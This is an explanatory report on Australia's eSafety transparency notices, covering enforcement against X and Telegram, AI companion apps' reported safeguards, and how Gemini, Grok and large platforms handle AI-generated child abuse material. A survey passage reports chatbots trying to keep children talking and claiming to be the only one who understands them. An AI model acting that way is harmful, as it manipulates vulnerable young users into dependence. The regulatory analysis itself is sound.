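# Australia's eSafety transparency notices and reports on generative AI harms

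## How eSafety makes companies report, and what happens when they resist

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's online safety regulator. Julie Inman Grant has held the post for ten years, and "eSafety" refers to both the Commissioner and the office. eSafety administers the Online Safety Act 2021, which gives it powers over social media, messaging apps, online games, websites and some services that run generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request). It can use these powers to make a company explain in writing how it protects its users. eSafety calls this demand a transparency notice and publishes summaries of the answers.

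In the notices, eSafety asks how a company is meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations ("the Expectations"), a list of steps the Australian Government wants online services to take. The Minister for Communications sets the list by legislative instrument and issued the first version in January 2022. Most of the Expectations are that a provider will take "reasonable steps" toward some end, such as keeping unlawful material off the service or dealing with complaints. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) explains that neither the Act nor the instrument defines "reasonable". Providers choose their own methods and must be able to justify them.

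The Minister added generative AI to the list by name on 30 May 2024. Under a new section 8A, providers are expected to take reasonable steps on the safety of generative AI capabilities. Other changes dealt with recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, and made the best interests of the child a primary consideration in designing any service that children are likely to use. The older items also cover AI output, because eSafety applies the Expectations to harmful material regardless of how it was made. For example, a social network is expected to deal with fake images that its users generated elsewhere.

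A company can fall short of the Expectations without breaking the law, and the most eSafety can do under this part of the Act is publish a statement of non-compliance. But a company must answer a notice about the Expectations if it is capable of doing so, and eSafety can ask the Federal Court to penalise one that doesn't. In 2025, for example, two chatbot companies told eSafety that they had no staff dedicated to trust and safety. That answer exposed them to bad publicity, but not to the fine they would have risked by leaving the question blank.

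The design relies on embarrassing companies. The government argued in the Explanatory Memorandum to the Act that reporting would improve services "through imposing reputational costs for non-compliance". Separate codes and standards under the same Act do bind companies, but they cover a narrower range of material. In November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which moves away from the voluntary model.

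### From notice to published summary

eSafety begins by choosing recipients. The Act tells it to consider how many complaints it has received about a service in the past 12 months, any deficiencies in the provider's safety practices or terms of use, earlier breaches of the reporting rules, and whether the provider already reports regularly to the government. It may add anything else it thinks relevant. In its guidance it mentions the number of children on a service, risky features such as livestreaming, and a lack of published safety information.

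eSafety's capacity also limits how many companies it questions at once. Its *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which staff prepared for a parliamentary hearing, says a one-off round should have about four recipients, because a larger group delays review and publication. eSafety gives this as part of the reason its October 2025 notices on AI companions (chatbots marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance) went to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, and not to ChatGPT. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* adds that the choice of recipients does not show how worried eSafety is about them, and that other services may be more or less compliant. The four companies are therefore not a representative sample or a list of the worst services.

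eSafety may be in discussions with a provider before it sends a formal notice. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was talking to it about the Expectations. eSafety still sent the notice on 16 October because the company might have come back. Once eSafety has decided to issue a notice, it will not normally accept the same information as a voluntary submission. A recipient that objects can ask for an internal review or apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions.

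Each notice contains a response template with questions that call for a yes or no, a figure, or a description. Twitter's February 2023 notice had 31 questions, most of which began with a yes/no or numerical item and then asked for an explanation, according to Justice Wheelahan's judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). The AI companion notices asked about staffing, age assurance (any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age), training data, the handling of user prompts and model outputs, and red-teaming (deliberately looking for ways to make a system misbehave so that they can be fixed).

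Providers must answer for a fixed reporting period, which was 1 July to 30 September 2025 for the AI companions and just over a year for Twitter. They get at least 28 days to respond, counted from the notice or from the end of the reporting period. They must follow the template's format to the extent that they are capable of doing so, and they cannot leave information out because it is commercially confidential. If a company does not collect a figure and cannot obtain it, it should offer other relevant data and check with eSafety that this is acceptable.

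eSafety publishes a summary of what providers report. Providers mark whatever they think eSafety should withhold, such as trade secrets or details that would help offenders, and give reasons. eSafety considers those reasons and decides what to publish. This takes time. The AI companion findings came out on 24 March 2026, almost six months after the period they describe. Some of the practices had changed by then, and eSafety lists the later changes separately.

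### Types of notice, and how many eSafety has sent

Under the Act, eSafety can give an individual company a periodic notice, which requires reports at set intervals, or a non-periodic notice, which requires a single report. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* gives the legal basis for each and describes a milder tool, the information request. eSafety can also make a reporting determination, which requires a whole class of services to report.

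| Tool | Legal basis | What it requires | If the provider does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic notice | Section 49 of the Act | Repeated reports, every 6 to 24 months | Formal warning, published statement, infringement notice, injunction, enforceable undertaking or court penalty |
| Non-periodic notice | Section 56 of the Act | One report | The same |
| Information request | Section 20 of the Expectations | Specified facts, such as Australian user numbers, within 30 days | Published statement of non-compliance, with no fine |

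Periodic notices let eSafety ask the same companies the same questions repeatedly and track changes. In July 2024 it issued them to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, Skype and WhatsApp. The companies had to report every six months for two years on sexual extortion and on child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), which in Australian law includes AI-generated material. Non-periodic notices suit new subjects, and eSafety used them for AI companions.

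By April 2026 eSafety had issued 27 non-periodic and 8 periodic notices and published 8 transparency reports. The brief also counts 11 information requests, but eSafety's web page *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, updated a week later, counts seven. That figure may leave out recent requests to game companies for user numbers, since the brief describes those separately from seven requests about age assurance in late 2024.

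eSafety has published two more reports since, bringing the total to at least ten. In mid-July it released the third report in its periodic series, on the large platforms, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*. On 2 October it published responses from Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam to its April notices, which The Queenslander described in *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). eSafety does not seem to have updated its own count of notices.

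### How far eSafety checks the answers

Providers have a legal duty to answer truthfully and accurately, but the process involves little checking of their answers. eSafety did not technically test what the four AI companion companies told it, for instance by opening an account in a child's name to see what the chatbot would do. Its findings therefore mostly describe what companies reported.

In the published findings, eSafety wrote that neither Chai nor Nomi "stated that they reported" CSEA to an enforcement authority or to the American clearing house for such reports. The parliamentary brief states outright that the two companies did not report it. The evidence supports only eSafety's wording, because a company's failure to mention reporting in its template response is weaker evidence than an inspection of its records.

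Other transparency reports appear to work the same way. eSafety's account of the periodic series is largely a list of what Microsoft, Discord and others said they had introduced, and the October report on games set out how four providers had responded. When eSafety decides whether to issue a formal statement of compliance or non-compliance, it compares a company's answers with its own investigations, reporting under the codes, and academic work. This checks the answers against other documents, which is different from testing a product. It has exposed at least one bad answer. In January 2024 eSafety issued a notification against X, formerly Twitter, for an inaccurate and incomplete response to a notice about online hate.

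eSafety does test products under its other powers. When it sent the games notices in April 2026, eSafety said it would directly test a separate set of commitments that Roblox had made under the codes and standards. By August its testers had found that adults could send connection requests to young Australian children without a parent's consent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026). Roblox then signed an undertaking that a court can enforce. So in the same year one company went through both procedures, a questionnaire about its safeguards and a trial of whether they worked, and the trial led to the binding promise.

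In a November 2026 statement marking ten years in the job, Inman Grant called for regulators to have the technical skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems independently. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work. Transparency notices mostly collect such policies and assurances. The notices are still useful, since a company's admission that it lacks a safeguard is fairly credible, but its claims that a safeguard exists and works deserve more caution.

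### Google, X and Telegram

By April 2026, eSafety had sent 35 notices and taken action over four of them, which went to three companies. The lightest action was against Google, which received a formal warning, with no fine, for failing to adequately answer some questions in a February 2023 notice about child sexual exploitation and abuse.

X received a notice in the same round and fought eSafety for three years. eSafety addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc. on 22 February 2023, with answers due on 29 March. On 15 March Twitter, Inc. merged into X Corp., the company through which Elon Musk held the business. X Corp. sent a report on the due date. eSafety replied on 6 April with a list of gaps, and X supplied further answers on 5 May.

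eSafety was not satisfied. In October 2023, as Cosoleto recounts in *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge*, it fined the company A$610,500. The fine took the form of an infringement notice, a penalty that a regulator issues without going to court and that the recipient can refuse to pay. X did not pay, and in December eSafety began civil penalty proceedings in the Federal Court. Meanwhile X had started a case of its own.

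According to eSafety's *Statement* on the hearing, X mainly argued that the notice went to Twitter, Inc., which ceased to exist in the merger, and that the duty to respond did not pass to its successor. eSafety said it feared that a win for X would set a precedent, allowing a foreign company to escape an Australian reporting duty by reorganising itself abroad. Justice Michael Wheelahan dismissed X's application in October 2024, and eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* records that X lost its appeal in July 2025.

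That left the penalty case, which is now over. X admitted the breach in a statement of agreed facts that went to the court on 1 May 2026. It also agreed to a penalty of A$650,000, plus A$100,000 toward eSafety's costs across three sets of proceedings. The admissions cover 14 of the 31 questions. X left items blank that it could have answered under three of them, and answered less fully than it could have under the other eleven. eSafety had also alleged when it sued that X failed to answer some questions truthfully and accurately. The court's declaration covers only missing and incomplete answers, so the case did not establish that X had misled the regulator.

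Wheelahan still had to decide whether the agreed sum was appropriate. He accepted in X's favour that the breach was short, that this was the first such notice Twitter had received, and that answering took significant time and resources. He nonetheless approved A$650,000 on 21 May, a figure close to the maximum, so that for a company of X's size it would be "not simply a cost of doing business". That amount may not be enough to achieve this. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* presents the outcome as confirming that companies serving Australians must follow Australian rules. The merger ruling probably matters more to eSafety than the money. The judge kept X's answers confidential because they describe how X detects abuse material, and offenders could use them to avoid detection.

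X has also contested a March 2024 notice that included questions about its chatbot Grok, in a separate Tribunal case about what eSafety may ask.

The messaging company Telegram answered eSafety 160 days late. eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$957,780, which Telegram did not pay. It argued in the Federal Court, much as X had, that eSafety had served the notice on Telegram FZ LLC when a different legal entity provides the service. Telegram later dropped the challenge, so no court ruled on the point.

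### The maximum penalty

eSafety has described the maximum fine for ignoring a notice in two incompatible ways. When it announced the AI companion notices in October 2025, eSafety warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, and it repeated the daily figure for the game companies in April 2026. The brief its staff wrote that same month has A$825,000 per contravention.

The X judgment supports the second version. The breach lasted 37 days, from 29 March to 5 May 2023, and Wheelahan accepted that the maximum penalty for all of it was A$687,500. If that maximum had applied to each day, the total would have exceeded A$25 million. The judgment is limited support because both sides had agreed on the figure and the judge heard no argument about it.

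eSafety's own fines look like daily counts. A$610,500 is exactly 37 times A$16,500, and Telegram's A$957,780 is more than the maximum for a single contravention. This is an inference from the numbers, but it would explain the language in the press releases. For a company deciding whether to answer, the safest reading is that a court will treat one late or incomplete report as one contravention unless eSafety persuades it otherwise.

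The law sets the maximum penalty for a company at 2,500 penalty units, and the government raises the value of a unit from time to time. The maximum was A$687,500 in 2023 and A$825,000 by late 2025, and it has probably risen again. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* gives the maximum for breaching a code or standard as A$54.6 million, up from A$49.5 million earlier in 2026. The same proportional increase would put the maximum for a transparency notice at A$910,000.

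On those numbers, breaking a binding rule can cost a company sixty times as much as refusing to answer a question. eSafety's next case against Telegram, filed in July 2026 over terrorist videos, relies on a binding standard, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026).

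## What four AI companion services told eSafety

The four companies that eSafety questioned in October 2025 differ in size and audience. Character.AI, the largest, accepts users from the age of 13 and, according to eSafety, had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi require users to be at least 18. Nomi had seven staff in total. eSafety asked all four how they had dealt with three kinds of material between July and September 2025: CSEA, content that encourages self-harm or suicide, and pornography, which here includes sexually explicit chat with a child.

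Character.AI had a draft notice and a list of likely questions before that period ended, according to eSafety's *Meeting with Character.AI* (2026), a staff briefing for a meeting on 23 September 2025. The company therefore had at least a week to improve its practices before 30 September, the date for which eSafety wanted staff numbers and details of age checks.

eSafety did not send these questions to the makers of ChatGPT or Grok. Its staff prepared an explanation for Parliament in April 2026. Besides the practical limit of about four recipients, eSafety considers a service's Australian usage and whether a notice would help the company understand Australian rules. On Grok, staff pointed to the notice that X had contested, which asked about safeguards against pro-terror material. The Tribunal sent the decision on that notice back to eSafety. Staff added that eSafety could still question other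 AI companies later. None of this explains the omission of ChatGPT in particular, and on Australian usage ChatGPT would have come first.

### How many children use AI companions

eSafety's figures on children come from its own survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, which ran from 2 February to 4 March 2026. It published the main results with the companion findings in March and promised the full report for May, but that came out in August. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, found that 78% of the children had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and 8% had used an AI companion. Altogether 79% had used one or the other. There are about 2.5 million Australians in this age group, so 8% is around 200,000 children.

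Character.AI was the most popular companion, and 5% of the children had used it. The figure for Chai was 1% in March and 2% in August, and eSafety did not explain the change. Only 0.4% had used Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi, or about eight and six children in the sample. Anima AI, which 2% had used, received no notice. eSafety described the four services as among the most popular companions for Australian children, but the survey supports this much better for Character.AI than for Chub AI or Nomi.

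The figure of 200,000 is a rough estimate. A market research company recruited the children through parents who had signed up for online surveys, so the sample was not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population. Some children may also have hidden their use from a parent. Among parents whose child had used a companion, only 43% knew about it. Use was higher among children with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%) and sexually diverse teenagers (27%), though the survey included only 96 teenagers in the second group.

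One in five children who had used an AI assistant or companion reported an inappropriate or potentially harmful interaction. Eight percent said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 5% said one had suggested that it was the only one who understood them. A 2026 amendment to the Digital Duty of Care Bill covers chatbots that encourage this sort of dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. But the researchers asked about assistants and companions together, and nearly ten times as many children had used an assistant as a companion. The harm figures therefore mostly describe assistants and are weak evidence about the four companies.

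By leaving out ChatGPT, eSafety also missed a service that many children use for personal reasons. Herbert and colleagues found that 70% of the children they surveyed had used ChatGPT, and that 49% of those users had done so for a personal reason, such as advice about their health or someone to chat with. These personal users made up about a third of all the children surveyed, four times the share who had used any AI companion for any purpose.

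### The companies' answers compared

Each company runs several AI models, such as one for text and another for images. eSafety withheld the number of models and published percentages instead. The table gives the share of each company's models that had no filter at a given point, along with other answers from eSafety's findings.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to under-age users | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
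| No prompt filter for new CSEA | 0% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| No prompt filter for self-harm or pornography | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
| No output filter for new CSEA | 0% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
| No output filter for self-harm | 0% | 11% | 89% | 17% or 83% |
| No output filter for pornography | 0% | 11% | 89% | 33% or 67% |
| Sent users to help over self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Red-teamed every model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
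| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

"New" CSEA is material that nobody has yet identified and added to a database, including anything a chatbot has just generated. Hash matching cannot find it, so companies need software that analyses the content itself, usually a classifier (a model trained to sort material into categories).

### Age checks

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on users to state their age, on app store ratings, or on both. Apple's ratings kept a child out only if a parent had switched on parental controls.

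Of the four services, Character.AI had built the most safeguards for children. Its under-18 version had stricter filters, fewer characters, reports for parents and a reminder after an hour of use. But a child who claimed to be an adult at sign-up got the adult version.

Chai removed characters from its public feed and default search if its classifiers flagged them as unsuitable for children, but it took no action against users it found to be under age. Chai and Chub AI both let users switch explicit material on or off. Chub AI reported that from July 2025 it had blocked every explicit companion for users in Australia. However, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message telling them to get around the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location: "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN".

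### Training data

A company can also try to keep harmful material out of a model's training data, but this gives only partial protection. eSafety warns that a model trained on innocent images of children and on adult pornography may still be able to produce CSEA.

Character.AI and Chai reported using classifiers to check the training data of the text models they had built themselves. Chub AI had built no text models. It used models that members of online communities had adapted and shared, and it adapted 56% of them further. It reported checking the extra training data of only 11% of these models for new child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material, and checking none of it for self-harm or pornography. Nomi said it did no initial training on its own model and checked only the later stages of training.

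No company used hash matching on the training data for its own models. Chai and Nomi said they did not train on images. Character.AI trained its multimodal models on datasets that other companies had already cleaned.

Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all trained their models further on users' conversations. If a company does not filter these conversations first, a sexual or suicidal conversation with one user can influence how the chatbot responds to another. Character.AI and Chai reported filtering for such content. Nomi reported a classifier for child sexual exploitation and abuse and self-harm, but mentioned none for pornography.

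### Filters on prompts and replies

A company can check both what the user types and what the model produces. Character.AI reported using classifiers to check both on every relevant model. Chai's checks had a gap, partly because another company hosted one of its models and checked the prompts but not the replies.

Chub AI had the fewest safeguards of the four services. On some models only, it compared prompts with a list of banned words to catch requests for new child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material. It did not check replies, and relied instead on choosing models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content.

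eSafety asked for the filters' error rates, but Chub AI had none to give and Nomi no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it used other measures, such as sampling to see how common bad material was. Character.AI's zeros in the table therefore show that it had a filter everywhere eSafety expected one, but not how much those filters caught.

User reports suggest that a lot of harmful material still got past the services' safeguards. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports of pornography, 1,527 of CSEA and 642 of self-harm material worldwide. Chai confirmed 540 reports across the same categories, and Nomi confirmed four. Nomi has far fewer users, and reports depend on people knowing how to make them, so its low count does not show that it is safer. In the survey, 52% of children who had used these tools were unsure how many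 of the tools had a reporting option. Chub AI's 47 reports all concerned drawings and all came from "trusted flaggers", meaning people or organisations with recognised expertise.

### How to read Nomi's percentages

eSafety reported that 17% of Nomi's models were its own, 67% were standard commercial models and 17% came from an online community. Nomi probably had only six models, because one, four and one out of six round to these percentages, and its other percentages also fit whole models out of six. Each 17% would then be one model. Twelve models would fit as well, but that seems a lot for seven staff.

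eSafety contradicts itself about how many of these models lacked output filters. In the text of its findings, Nomi had no filter for self-harm on 17% of its models and none for pornography on 33%. In the description of the accompanying chart, those are the shares that did have filters, and 83% and 67% had none. On a total of six, the number without a self-harm filter is either one or five, and the number without a pornography filter is either two or four. Someone probably swapped "with" and "without" in one of the two places. The CSEA figure cannot show which, because it is 50% either way.

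The percentages are also shares of models, not of conversations. Nomi's own model, which eSafety calls the service's main proprietary model, had no pornography filter on prompts or replies. If most chats went through it, most chats had no such filter, whichever version of the figures is right.

### Responses to users in distress

eSafety reported that, of the four services, only Character.AI directed users to help when they wrote about self-harm. Character.AI checked prompts against a list of terms, and in its under-18 version it also ran a classifier on the chatbot's replies. The September 2025 briefing describes a pop-up that directed users to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. eSafety did not say publicly whether Australians saw a local number.

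Chai's position is less clear than the table suggests. It told eSafety that when a prompt indicated self-harm, a different model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety still lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to support. eSafety does not explain why, but it may be counting only referrals to outside services.

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which is software that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. It can pick up a conversation that is turning dark even if the user never types an obvious keyword. None of the four used it. Chai said it had rejected the method on purpose, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", and that it tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation instead. This is a reasonable objection, since someone writing a sad scene is not necessarily sad. But it only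 helps if Chai's alternative works, and Chai did not use prompt filters on 22% of its models.

Nomi argued that it needed no separate tool because a well-trained language model learns to detect distress and respond with empathy. This leaves no other safeguard if the chatbot misreads a user. Character.AI said it was working on a sentiment analysis system.

### Abuse material and staffing

Chub AI had the weakest filters but reported the firmest response to CSEA. It said that when it detected CSEA images in prompts, it removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority, warned the user that this was a crime and deleted the account.

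Character.AI reported known CSEA images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, but did not report prompts that asked for new CSEA. It did not ban or suspend users for such prompts unless the model produced the material. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for CSEA, which eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Chai nor Nomi mentioned reporting CSEA to anyone, and neither warned users who asked for it that they might be committing a crime.

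Staff numbers explain some of the differences. Character.AI had 37 safety staff: 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi's zero means that nobody worked on safety full time, since it said its seven employees shared the work. But even a tiny company can send users to a crisis line or prohibit instructions for suicide in its terms of service, and neither Chub AI nor Nomi specifically did so.

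### What changed afterwards, and why

All four companies made changes after eSafety first approached them. In its press release, eSafety called the changes to age checks and Chub AI's departure "positive developments", and said they followed the notices but not that the notices caused them. Inman Grant also credited Character.AI with "taking important steps to uplift its safety practices", according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. The evidence that the notices caused the changes varies by company.

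Chub AI was already in discussions with eSafety when it left Australia on 1 October 2025, so eSafety's questions are a plausible reason for its departure. However, eSafety has not published the company's own reason, and Chub AI had been restricting explicit content in Australia since July, citing the law. Leaving Australia does not make the service safer for children in other countries.

Nomi probably provides the strongest case for the notices. After the reporting period, it gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child sexual exploitation and abuse and any encouragement of self-harm. It also said it had improved its detection of both and promised further age assurance. These are small fixes on the points eSafety had asked about.

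Character.AI made the biggest change. On 29 October 2025, less than two weeks after receiving its notice, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. eSafety had made the notices public six days earlier (MLex, *AI-companion providers served with legal notices, Australian regulator says*, 2025). But the company was under heavier pressure in the US, where the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into it and six other companies, and parents of teenagers who had died by suicide were suing it. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, a lawyer for some of the families said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation.

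The rollout also suggests that Character.AI was responding to events in the United States. In late November, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the company was checking ages only there, and an Australian notice would be unlikely to lead a company to check American users first. Australian checks began in early 2026. eSafety's accounts differ on when Australian children lost access to chat. *Character.AI*, its guide for families, gives 25 November 2025, while the March findings give early 2026. The ban may have applied from November to children who gave their real age, and the checks may later have caught some of the others. A lawyer for several of the plaintiffs told Fortune (2025) that the ban did nothing about the design features that make people of any age emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

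Chai told eSafety that it had improved its reporting system and now redirected some harmful prompts in real time. It also said that it did not offer free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before Australia's binding codes on age-restricted material took effect for AI services. Requiring a subscription may put children off, but it does not verify users' ages.

JanitorAI, another chatbot service, was not among the four recipients, but it scheduled age verification for Australian users from 24 April 2026. In *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK*, the company told users that the law required this, and named the Australian codes and the fines for ignoring them. Binding rules were enough to make JanitorAI act without a transparency notice, and they may well explain much of what Chai and Character.AI did in Australia in early 2026.

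## Generative AI and deepfakes on the large platforms

The notices to AI companion companies dealt only with AI, but generative AI is a side topic when eSafety questions the large platforms. eSafety's *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025), on terrorist and violent extremist material, has more than 240 pages, about 11 of them on generative AI. eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025), the first periodic report on CSEA, has about six such pages out of 155. Those pages cover Google's Gemini and Meta AI in some detail. They mention ChatGPT, which most of the children in eSafety's survey had used, only as a feature that Apple offers through a contract with OpenAI.

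### Complaints about Gemini

In March 2024 eSafety sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X. The notices covered 1 April 2023 to 29 February 2024. eSafety also asked Google how many complaints it had received about illegal material that users suspected Gemini had generated. Google reported 258 complaints about terrorist material and 86 about child sexual exploitation and abuse material. eSafety published the figures in March 2025, calling them a "world-first insight", and news outlets including China Daily (2025) repeated them.

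The figure of 86 stands, but the 258 was misleading. In May 2025 Google pointed out that the 258 included all the complaints it had reviewed under Gemini's "Dangerous Content" policies, which cover more than terrorism. eSafety accepted this and corrected its wording that July in its *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025), but gave no new figure for terrorism alone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 963* still describes all 258 as complaints about "deepfake terrorism content". "Deepfake" is doubtful too, because users can complain about any Gemini reply, including plain text.

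The counts show that some people were alarmed enough by Gemini's output to complain, but not how often Gemini produced illegal material. Google could not tell eSafety how many of the complaints it had confirmed, so many may have been mistaken. The counts could also be far too low, because normally only the person who typed the prompt sees the reply, and someone who wanted abuse material has little reason to report getting it. Users also had no specific category to choose. The feedback button offered "Offensive/unsafe", "Not factually correct" and "Other", and the alternative was a legal form that took several steps to reach. eSafety did not publish the number of Gemini users or replies alongside the complaints, so nobody can work out a rate or compare Gemini with another chatbot.

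### Google's checks on each kind of material

Google's description of its safeguards is more useful than its complaint counts because it shows where the company treated terrorist material less strictly than child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material.

| Check on Gemini | CSEA | Terrorist and violent extremist material |
|---|---|---|
| Images that users upload | Hash matching against known images | No hash matching, but a classifier for policy violations |
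| Text prompts | Dedicated classifier | General classifier that covers violent content |
| Gemini's replies | General classifiers, plus one for sexually explicit replies | General classifiers |
| Training data | Hash matching, classifiers and blocked web addresses | Blocked web addresses and a filter for some violent images |
| Red-teaming | Found violations, so Google blocked more terms | Found no vulnerabilities |

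eSafety objected to the lack of hash matching for terrorist images, since Google already used it on YouTube and Drive with data from a shared industry database. On training data, Google had a reason for the difference. It said that it leaves some objectionable material in so that a model can learn to recognise it, but that it makes an exception for CSEA.

Google's red-teaming found no weakness related to terrorism, but during the same period users were filing complaints under the policies that cover it. Those complaints may have been unfounded or about something else, but the testers may also have missed a problem that users found.

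Meta had not yet launched Meta AI in Australia when it received its notice. It told eSafety that it had assessed the risks of terrorist and child exploitation material, and that its Australian team had red-teamed the product before launch. eSafety published no test results or complaint figures for Meta AI.

### X's challenge to questions about Grok

eSafety's notice to X in the same round included questions about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material. X asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced, to review eSafety's decision to send the notice.

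The dispute was about the "manner and form" of the report that eSafety can demand. According to eSafety, the Tribunal had to decide whether the Commissioner can ask questions, and whether those questions can focus on a subtopic such as terrorist material. It found that she can ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations, and it sent the decision back to eSafety. The case was still open when eSafety published its report in March 2025, but eSafety listed it as finalised by 27 February 2026.

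eSafety kept the power to send questionnaires, on which the whole scheme depends. X also gained something. The Tribunal sent the decision back, probably because it was not satisfied with every question, and eSafety has published no answers from X about Grok and terrorism.

A new notice to X might be easier to defend than the original, which eSafety sent about ten weeks before the Minister explicitly added generative AI to the Expectations. eSafety could now tie questions about Grok directly to section 8A.

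### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026 eSafety raised a different concern about Grok, which people were using to make sexualised images of others, including children. eSafety said the reports it received had risen from almost none to several within a couple of weeks, though the total was still small. As with Gemini, a small number of complaints is poor evidence of how many images exist, because the people shown may not know about them.

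eSafety wrote to X to ask what safeguards it had against this misuse. It said that it would order the removal of images that met the legal threshold, and that binding codes and standards already required X to detect and remove CSEA. It did not describe its letter as a transparency notice, so X may have had no legal duty to answer. eSafety's statement contains no reply from X.

The statement also mentions earlier notices to X about CSEA and Grok. This probably refers to the March 2024 notice, because the February 2023 notice predated Grok, and because eSafety's AI questions to Google in March 2024 covered both terrorism and CSEA. If so, the Tribunal case helps explain why the public had no account of Grok's safeguards when the images appeared.

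### Why hash matching misses newly generated images

The periodic reports deal mainly with how companies detect CSEA on services such as email, messaging and file storage. A basic tool is hash matching. A hash is a number that software calculates from a file and that works like a fingerprint. Someone first has to find an abuse image, confirm what it shows and add its hash to a database. The platform then hashes each file that users upload and checks the database for a match.

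Some hashes match only exact copies, so a tiny edit to the image prevents a match. Tools such as PhotoDNA can also recognise altered versions. This matters a lot when material spreads quickly. Facebook found 800 visually distinct versions of the 2019 Christchurch attack video within days. But a newly generated AI image has no hash in any database, and neither does a new photograph of real abuse. Hash matching can catch later copies once someone has confirmed the image and added its hash to a database.

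Classifiers can find such images, and human reviewers usually check what the software flags. The child-safety organisation Thorn reports that its classifier has 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 images it flags are abuse material. Precision does not measure how many abuse images the classifier misses.

A classifier can flag an AI-generated image without identifying it as AI-generated. The companies' answers about new CSEA are therefore relevant to AI-generated images, but they do not show how many there are. eSafety cites the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, about 0.3% of the 20.5 million reports it received that year. The true share may be higher, because companies cannot always tell whether an image is AI-generated.

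### What the companies said about their own AI features

The first periodic report, published in August 2025, covers June to December 2024. eSafety asked Apple, Discord, Google, Meta and Snap about AI-generated CSEA.

Google and Meta, which ran their own models, said they had checked all potential training data for known and new child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material. Both had also red-teamed their models for it. Apple also red-teamed, and tested image generation about twice a month. Discord and Snap, which offered AI features from other companies, did no red-teaming for CSEA and cited legal barriers.

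A tester who gets a model to produce CSEA may be committing a crime, and Meta complained that US federal law gives testers no immunity. Meta still tested as far as it believed the law allowed, and Google ran simulated attacks without directly asking the model for abuse material. The law does not fully explain why Discord and Snap did no such testing.

A company that uses another company's model can ask the supplier for assurances about red-teaming and training data. Snap required none for any of its four AI features, including the chatbot My AI. Apple required its suppliers to keep CSEA out of their training data, but did not require them to use any particular tools. On red-teaming, Apple cited its contract terms and OpenAI's public statements about safety. Discord cited its rules for the outside developers who make AI apps for its users, and said it had no access to their models.

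### Detection of new material over three rounds

eSafety published the second periodic report in February 2026 and the third in July. They cover the first and second halves of 2025. The table shows where four companies did not look for new CSEA in the first two rounds, and some of the improvements they had reported by the end of 2025.

| Company | Where it did not look for new CSEA | Later improvements |
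|---|---|---|
| Apple | Any service, though iMessage and FaceTime warned some users about nudity | Warnings on by default for all declared under-18s, up from under-13s |
| Google | Gmail, Chat, Meet and Messages, and Drive unless an account looked suspicious | Hash matching for known videos on Gmail, Chat and Gemini |
| Microsoft | OneDrive, Outlook and Teams | A tool to detect live abuse in Teams video calls |
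| Snap | Private Stories and Chat, unless a user reported the material | Better matching of known images and videos on Stories |

Discord and Meta did better at the start of the series. Discord ran tools to detect new child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material on all server and direct messages, and Meta ran classifiers on everything on Facebook and Threads. But on Messenger and in Instagram's private messages, Meta checked only what users reported.

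Since then, the platforms have mostly improved their detection of known material, which does little about newly generated images. Among the improvements that eSafety highlighted, only Google's new hash matching changed an AI product. It catches a known abuse video that someone uploads to Gemini, but not a new one that Gemini might generate. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* still lists the failure to detect new CSEA among the main gaps.

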